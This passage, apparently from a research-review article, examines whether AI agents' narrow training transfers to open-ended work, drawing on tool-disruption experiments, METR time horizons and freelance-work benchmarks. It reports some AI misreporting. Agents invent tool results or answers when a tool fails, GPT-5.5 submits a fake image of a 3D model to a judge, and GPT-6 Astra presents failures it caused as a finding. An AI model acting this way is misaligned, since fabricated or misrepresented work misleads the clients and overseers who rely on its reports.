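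Lv and colleagues then changed the questions, the tools, the feedback and finally the subject. In one test, a tool kept its name but its new description prohibited using it. In another, the tool returned a message that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. A further test reversed the order in which the agent had to use two tools.

The model that had learned by imitation did badly on all of these. It often continued with its usual procedure as if the tool had worked, and made up the expected result. The model trained by reinforcement learning was more adaptable. It usually followed an instruction to switch tools, and it coped better when the subject changed from addresses to medical appointments. But it too did much worse when the order of the tools changed.

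Both versions also struggled to recognise impossible tasks. When an essential tool failed and there was no alternative, the imitation-trained model ignored the error. The model trained by reinforcement learning often noted that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because every training task had a solution and rewards depended on the answer, so training never rewarded the model for stopping.

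They then mixed disrupted examples into the imitation training. The first three columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell from its level with unchanged tools.

| Disruptions added to training | Prohibited tool | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
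| Reworded tool names and descriptions | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

This is good evidence that variety in training matters, but only some of the benefits spread. Reworded descriptions helped with the reversed order of tools as well as the prohibited tool. Practice with unexpected feedback did almost nothing to teach the model to refuse impossible tasks, which it learned only from examples of refusing.

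The model was a small one from 2024, so a leading agent of late 2026 would probably handle many of these changes easily. Developers can add only the disruptions they think of, which is a problem for open-ended work.

### From single tasks to long careers

Most training starts each task with a blank record, but an agent at work accumulates messages, files and notes. Froger and colleagues tested what difference this makes by giving agents up to 40 programming tasks in a single session. The tasks and scoring did not change, so the researchers could compare each result with the same task done separately.

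Reusing their earlier work saved agents effort, but it could also mislead them. On the personal-assistant tasks, one agent wrote a short program that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent reused the saved program in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. In 1,574 attempts with such programs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when the program had a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked that it had found everything.

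Froger and colleagues then compared several ways of training Muse Glimmer-30B on the personal-assistant tasks. Some versions trained on single tasks and others on six in a row. Some also started with a long record of earlier work, including many failures. The table gives success rates (%) on programming tasks, which none of the training covered.

| Training | Tasks done separately | Tasks done in one session |
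|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a long record | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks in a row | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long record | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Ordinary practice on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. Practice with a long record removed most of the performance loss, even though the record was about email and calendars and the test was about software. This is clearer evidence of a general working habit than Surge's experiment, because Froger and colleagues varied the training conditions separately. Adding six tasks in a row to the long record had little effect on success but made the agent more efficient.

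Some leading models already had this skill. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did nearly as well in long programming sessions as on separate tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains agents to explore an environment and update their notes about it between tasks, so that they improve as they work. Its results with two Qwen models suggest this ability can carry over to new subjects.

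### Still bounded tasks

Together, these experiments varied several features that separate narrow tasks from open-ended agency. The jobs were longer, the tools were less familiar, and in customer-service tests a simulated person responded to the agent. But every task came with a goal and a way to score the result. Even Froger and colleagues' long sessions consisted of independent tasks, much like METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row.

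*ReLiveGym* (2026) comes closer to unsupervised work. Its agents follow real news, market and social-media posts, replayed in order over simulated weeks, and must decide when to act. The best way to decide varied between tasks and sometimes between models. But the agents cannot affect the replayed events, and they still start with an assigned task.

Goal-directed execution has the same limit. As Ritchie and colleagues define it, the agent takes its main goal from the instruction and derives smaller goals from that. An agent managing a company's finances would also have to decide whether to spend the month cutting costs, raising money or investigating a suspicious supplier. None of these experiments tested whether broader training improves that kind of choice.

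## Do the findings about people apply to language models?

Narrow practice has much the same result in AI agents as in people, in that most of the benefit stays close to the practised task. It is tempting to go further and use a century of research on people to predict how far agents will get. The argument would run like this:

1. Practice at one task rarely makes people better at unrelated ones.
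2. This is because practice builds specific facts, methods and habits, which help only if another task uses them and the person notices that it does.
3. Language models learn from practice in the same way.
4. Open-ended work has little in common with the tasks that developers use for training.
5. Training on narrow tasks will therefore not make an agent good at open-ended work.

Research on memory exercises and other short courses supports the claim about unrelated tasks, although years of schooling raise people's scores in many subjects. The explanation that people learn specific facts and habits also fits most of the human evidence. The overlap between open-ended work and training tasks depends on the tasks, and developers keep adding new ones to training. The assumption that models learn as people do is the most doubtful part of the argument.

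### How models differ from people

Unlike a beginner at chess, who knows almost nothing about the game, a language model has usually processed a great deal of text about a job before anyone trains it to do that job. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in text that covers most fields of human work. Later training may therefore bring out an ability the model already has rather than build a new one. For example, training a model to check records before acting could improve both its accounting and its programming, because it already has the knowledge that both require.

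In pretraining, a single kind of practice brings broad benefits. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models trained to predict the next word overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. But the text they learned from contained examples of many such tasks, so pretraining is more like a long and varied education than a course of memory exercises.

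A model also uses the same parameters for everything it does, so training on one task can have large side effects on others. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the average effect on other tasks was small, as it is in people, but a few individual effects were large, some positive and some negative.

Models can also practise far more than any person can. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once in hundreds of environments, and every copy of the finished model benefits. People need far transfer because they can't train for every job they might have, but a developer may be able to train a model for so many jobs that few remain unfamiliar. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has any limit in principle, but expects it to be expensive if skills transfer poorly, because developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. The approach also works only for jobs that a developer can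 simulate and score, which excludes much open-ended work.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

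pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. Pass@k with a large k, such as 256, gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 80% of attempts and never solves the harder one. The table shows the model's average pass@k.

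| Attempts at each problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the original model does better when both get nine or more attempts at each problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after.

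Yue and colleagues checked the original model's working on 25 problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain its correct answers. The original model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so training had apparently favoured methods that were already available. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did increase the range of problems it could solve.

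*What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model and found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence of lost ability, because on a test of 30 problems it would amount to a single problem.

### Reaching problems that were out of reach

When every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this. They identified problems that a model could barely solve, or could not solve, in 256 attempts, then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised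 average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

The new solutions began with the teacher, so this result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation. It suggests that reinforcement learning can build on a few outside examples. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites a claim that much longer reinforcement learning can also extend a model's range, but describes this as difficult without a large set of example solutions.

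Agents may have more opportunity to discover something new, because each result can lead to an action they could not have planned at the start. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first identify the director. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore used a measure called pass@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the maximum number of rounds of tool use in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds per attempt.

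| 100 test questions of each kind | Solved before training | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics without searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities on questions where one search depends on another. The mathematics results show that a few problems can change in either direction without any overall improvement. But the agent became able to solve ten search questions and lost the ability to solve two, an imbalance that chance alone would produce only about 4% of the time. The evidence that the new abilities are specific to dependent searches is weaker, because the gain was the same for independent ones. The two kinds of question differed mainly under imitation learning,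 which reduced the number of dependent questions the model could solve from 77 to 73 and raised the number of independent ones from 82 to 85.

*KARL* (2026) also reports evidence that training gave a search agent new ability. The agent did better in two attempts after training than in sixteen before it. Greater reliability could produce the same result. If training raised an agent's chance of success from 5% to 50% per attempt, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, compared with 56% for sixteen attempts before training.

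Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A company gets little value from a correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts if it can't tell which attempt is correct. Reliability is even more important in long tasks. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, training that raises its success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 0.5% to about 60%. Before the training, the agent would still have a 73% chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts, so by that measure it could probably already do the task, but in practice the training would have turned an unusable agent into a useful one.

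If training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, it is more like giving people a hint about the doctor and the tumour than teaching them chess. A short course of training could then have wide effects, but these would depend on what the model had already learned. Books and company reports describe how people run businesses, but they rarely record every decision, mistake and result over several years. Pretraining may therefore teach models less about open-ended work than about mathematics or programming, leaving less ability for later training to bring out.

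### Where models resemble people

Identical-elements theory explains much of the pattern in the agent experiments, such as why practice at searching helped an agent shop online. It explains the results from the simulated home and the simulated laboratory less well, because the two look alike but practice in one did not improve performance in the other.

Models also fail to use what they have learned. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested models on tasks that combine several simple skills, with examples of both the simple and the combined tasks in the prompt. Success depended heavily on whether the model recognised that a task was a combination and matched each skill to the right step. This is similar to how people remembered the story of the general and the fortress but did not think of it when they read about the tumour.

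Developers cannot solve this by training on every sequence of skills. With h skills, a task of T steps has hᵀ possible sequences, so 20 skills and five steps give 3.2 million. An agent doing open-ended work has to recognise for itself which skills a new problem requires.

These similarities make the human research useful for predicting where transfer will fail. The research is a poor guide to the amount of transfer to expect, because pretraining, shared parameters and the scale of practice can all change that amount.

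### Learning on the job

A new manager can start badly and improve over several months, but most AI models cannot learn from their own work in a lasting way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's parameters stay fixed once its developer has released it. A chatbot that appears to remember a user uses notes stored in a separate database. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release, is still an active area of research.

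Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of whether models learn from experience. A model repeatedly plays a board game and can take notes to use in later games. The game is obscure, so the model is unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of such learning.

By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), it did so by exploiting one unusually powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding such a card is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that the model can gradually master a complicated activity. The best models have also improved rapidly at another card game, Slay the Spire, and now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. That improvement came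 from several months of AI development, not from one model practicing.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* notes that updating a model's parameters as it works can erase earlier skills and make later learning harder, while learning only from text in the prompt usually brings smaller gains. It proposes combining the two, with quick changes to the text and slow changes to the parameters. *When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes and longer prompts could provide useful continual learning in 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. The *Connect the Dots* experiments, in which agents learned to update their notes between tasks, offer some support for this.

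Notes might be enough for an agent to learn a company's approval rules or a supplier's habits. They may be less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when a negotiation is about to fail. An agent may not learn those skills until its developer trains a new version.

### The general factor in people and models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single underlying ability, "general intelligence" or *g*. Researchers often measure it by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, known as the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this component's share of the variance is

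[1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K

If every pair among twelve tests had a correlation of 0.4, the first principal component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.4) ÷ 12 = 45% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this share is typically 40–60% in people.

Yet training one ability barely improves the others. One possible reason is that *g* reflects something exercises do not change, such as the speed of the brain. Another is that *g* has no single cause. Krakauer describes a theory in which each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. In that case, *g* summarizes a person's abilities, much like an average, and there is no separate general ability to train.

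Language models show the same pattern. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced models' scores to a few components and used those components to predict performance on new tasks (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). The same year, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer notes that they interpreted this factor as a measure of achievement, not intelligence.

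Several newer estimates are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79% for 96 combinations of model and settings on twelve tests. Epoch AI estimates only about half, using a more varied set of tests with many missing scores. It also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into a single scale.

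Because of the general factor, a model's score on one set of bounded tasks can be a good guide to its performance on another. In Zhu's data, models' average scores on the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on four tests of professional or agentic work, while release date and model size accounted for 46%.

### Why a general factor does not prove transfer

Newer models usually have more data, more computing power and more training of every kind than older ones. Their scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Suppose a developer trains accounting and programming completely separately, and a model's score in each is its training budget plus an independent amount of luck. If the variance of budgets is four times the variance of luck, the correlation between the two scores is

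4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

This is almost the same as the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data. But putting more resources into accounting alone would not improve programming performance.

There is evidence that the general factor in language models partly reflects their size and release date. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of models is largely a stand-in for size. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true reduction could be zero. Epoch AI similarly warns that tests appear to agree more closely when they cover models from a wide range of dates.

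Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on most tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI also found a smaller second factor, which slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, especially Anthropic's Claude models, from models with the opposite strengths. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

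Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers change one kind of practice and measure the effect on other tasks. In Xi and colleagues' small worlds, only a small part of the gain carried over to other tasks. A larger part apparently carried over in Surge's experiment with office work. Both results count against the idea that training any skill improves all the others equally, and the office-work result also counts against the idea that every skill is completely separate.

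### Uneven abilities

Comparisons with people can also make human ability seem more general than it is. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and most would struggle to survive in the wilderness without tools and knowledge from others. These weaknesses rarely matter because people have built institutions around their strengths. A finance department keeps ledgers because memory is unreliable, and requires second signatures because people make mistakes and sometimes steal. It also divides the work into jobs one person can do.

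An AI agent might fail in one of those jobs because the job does not suit it, rather than because it lacks some general ability. For example, an employer can assume that an accountant will remember yesterday's conversation with a supplier, but an agent needs a harness that records it. The same agent might succeed with better tools or a different division of work.

This argument does not imply that every difference in generality comes from how jobs are designed. Some goals, such as building a power station, stay the same however people divide the work, and people achieved them long before language models existed. People also invented ledgers, signatures and the division of labour, which compensate for their weaknesses. An agent that can recognise its own weaknesses and build similar supports has more open-ended agency than one that needs people to redesign each new job around it.

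## Do scores on checkable tasks predict performance on open-ended work?

Language models that do well on one bounded test tend to do well on others, but nearly all of those tests have answers that a program can check. In open-ended work, people often have to judge the result, sometimes months later. Many forecasts of what agents will soon be able to do rely on METR's time horizon, which also comes mostly from checkable tasks. The accuracy of those forecasts depends on how well performance on checkable tasks predicts performance on open-ended work.

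### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents, and times them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies mainly on experts' estimates.

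Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the standard model of competence, σ(a(θ − b)), with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

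METR gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (reproduced in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 ÷ 25)ᵏ = 4, and k is about 0.81. These numbers determine the rest of the curve.

| Human working time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
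| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The true curve was probably a little steeper, because METR (2026) later found that a statistical setting had slightly flattened all its curves.

Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success can therefore be an average over tasks with very different success rates.

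The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but the data cannot support an estimate that precise. In a METR review of the method's limits, one of the method's main developers estimates that measuring such high reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty.

### Difficulty, not endurance

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than the people METR timed. An agent could also run for a week on simple jobs and still have a short time horizon.

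The person in the comparison is also a newcomer. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. None of the tasks in METR's earlier suites involved repeated exchanges with a person. According to the review, a three-year horizon could therefore mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or with none.

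Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the time-horizon graph to suggest AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. The graph's 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. If those times were all off in the same direction by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, so the estimated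 rate of improvement is more reliable than any single horizon.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate of progress. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

### The November 2026 update

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a new set that includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

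METR originally forecast that the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 27 hours would take log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or less than ten months at the current pace.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. An error of the size ErnestScribbler considered would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Even 12 hours is a large advance on March 2025.

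Agents also do well on some tasks that are expensive to attempt. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Separately, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because it did well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each attempt uses costly computing time, but the result is easy to measure as the time taken to reach a target score. Expensive feedback is evidently not a complete barrier when the feedback is clear.

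Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A good test has to measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on and give informative results, and its designer may not learn for months whether it does. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

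But the designs have improved. A year earlier, METR rated models' designs "clearly below the bar", while it rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so a model can apparently clear this bar without producing anything they would want to use.

METR is much less certain about models' judgment than about their software skills, because it has too few judgment-heavy tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The results show that the best models are still weak at some judgment-heavy work, but METR cannot use them to calculate a figure for judgment comparable to the 27-hour figure for software.

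### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Earlier work had found signs of this gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, rated its longer tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, such as whether mistakes were irreversible, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Agents succeeded less often on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

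That similarity is encouraging for using checkable tasks to forecast progress elsewhere. However, no task in the study had more than eight of the sixteen factors, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Agents may improve at the same rate on clean and fairly messy tasks but at a different rate on very messy ones.

In July 2025, METR extended its method to other fields and again found exponential improvement, but from very different levels. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. This gap is between subjects, not between checkable and open-ended work, since a program can easily check whether an agent has clicked the right button.

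Another METR study evaluated the same code with automatic tests and with a broader review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source software projects and passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. When METR's reviewers judged the code as a whole, none of the passing work they examined was ready to add to the project. It often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. The sample was small and the model is now old, but the result is informative because both scores are for the same code. The automatic tests measured whether the code worked but missed other things its users cared about.

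### Scores on paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to score AI agents on real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Judges compare the agent's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects judged acceptable.

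The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest published score so far. The newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do not yet have published scores.

Some press reports, including one in The Decoder, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. 16.1% is 35 of those 218 and 15.8% is 38 of all 240, so the center probably scored the remaining projects later.

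Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. The newer agents also ran in a harness where a second agent checked their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

The typical freelance project took a professional 11.5 hours, but 新智元 reports that human working time did not predict which projects agents would find difficult. OpenAI similarly found that the price of a freelance software job, a rough indication of the work involved, did not correlate with a model's chance of success. So a long time horizon on one set of tasks cannot simply be converted into a success rate on another. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 11.5 hours on METR's tasks would not necessarily complete roughly half of the freelance projects.

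The index isn't a pure test of open-ended agency either. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. The client has already decided what to commission. Many failures may also come from unfamiliarity with design software or from poor vision, as in METR's comparison between subjects.

Its results do show how hard quality can be to check. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model. Training on AI judges' scores could therefore reward work that a client would reject.

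Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the points on which Epoch would assess an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check could confirm that the experiment ran and the percentages were correct, but someone still had to notice that the result was meaningless.

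Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. But Epoch had already removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If testers remove each task that agents master, the average score can stay low even as agents take over more of the work.

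### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies also give agents real research work, and the results can be compared with test scores. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) two days before METR's update. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

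These differences do not correspond closely to how easy the work is to check. Much inference code can be checked by measuring whether it runs correctly and how fast. Real work can be harder than a test without requiring more judgment. Agents may have struggled with inference code because it required knowledge of a large existing system, which METR's self-contained tasks are designed not to require.

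Naam (2026) uses such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates horizons of about nine minutes for Google's research tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The corresponding METR horizons would be 41 and 33 times longer.

Naam's comparison is weaker than it looks because the long METR horizons for these models were extrapolated from their scores on the Capabilities Index, not measured. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably around two hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Real work seems to contain more short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, and this lowers the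 80% horizon most.

### A steady delay or a widening gap?

Agents are clearly worse at open-ended work than their scores on checkable tasks would suggest. The disagreement is about how this gap will change. One possibility is that both kinds of skill improve at the same rate, with open-ended skill some distance behind. The delay would then be

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 12 months, and a hundredfold gap means only two years. Anyone who expects this pattern will treat today's poor results in open-ended work as a sign of what agents cannot do yet.

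The similar trends on clean and messy tasks support this view, as do METR's findings across different fields. Models' progress at designing evaluations also fits it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months between October 2025 and July 2026, which is close to METR's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the harness and the budgets changed and a percentage cannot keep doubling.

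Alternatively, developers may be improving the skills they can check, while other skills improve more slowly. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and METR notes in its review that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. A test made of such tasks is therefore likely to resemble the training, even if developers have never seen its questions. In the small text worlds and in Surge's office-work experiment, agents gained much more on tasks like those in training than on others.

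If skill at checkable tasks doubled every 3.6 months and open-ended skill doubled every 7.2, a tenfold gap between them would become a hundredfold gap in two years, even though agents would become ten times better at open-ended work. Long time horizons would then be an increasingly poor guide to what agents could do without close direction.

Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Naam estimates that the gap between company records and extrapolated horizons has roughly tripled since June, but this increase could reflect errors in the extrapolation or changes in the tasks that staff give to agents as the agents improve.

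There is good evidence that open-ended skill is improving, but little good evidence on whether it is improving as fast as scores on checkable tasks. Most of the support for equal rates comes from 2025, from tasks that were only moderately messy. Developers have since done much more reinforcement learning on checkable work, so the relationship may have changed. More varied training might help skill transfer more widely, or it might raise test scores without doing so.

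### Scores have no natural scale

Even with perfectly accurate scores, whether checkable and open-ended performance improve at "the same rate" depends on whether we compare them by ratio or by difference, and either choice is valid. Suppose the horizon on checkable tasks rises from 1 hour to 27, while on open-ended tasks it rises from 6 minutes to 2.7 hours. Both have grown 27-fold, so the checkable horizon is still ten times as long, but the difference between them has grown from 54 minutes to more than 24 hours.

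*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available unit settles such questions. Test scores lack an interval scale like that of temperature, where each extra degree represents the same increase. A few more correct answers may reflect a small or large improvement in ability. If one pupil gets six of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

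Lewis thinks time horizons have the same weakness, even though they are measured in hours. A model's horizon is approximately an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, so the steep curve of time horizons and the much straighter line of the Capabilities Index can show the same progress on different scales. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. The index is also partly arbitrary, because a statistical assumption determines how many points a given improvement is worth.

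Lewis's argument mostly doesn't affect rankings, since a model that scores higher is still probably better. It also doesn't affect the dates when agents reach a given level of skill, because stretching or compressing the scale wouldn't change them. Researchers could record when agents first match a junior employee, a typical professional and a leading expert on checkable work in one field, and when they reach the same levels on work that people judge. If judged work lagged by about a year at every level, the two kinds of skill would be following the same path. If the lag grew from one year to two and then four, the gap would be widening, whatever units the scores use.

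Nobody has published such a series. It would need pairs of tasks that match in subject, length, tools and background knowledge, and differ only in whether a program can score them. Several generations of models would have to attempt the same pairs with comparable harnesses and budgets, and human judges would have to grade the work without knowing its source. Testers would also have to keep tasks in the series after agents had mastered them.

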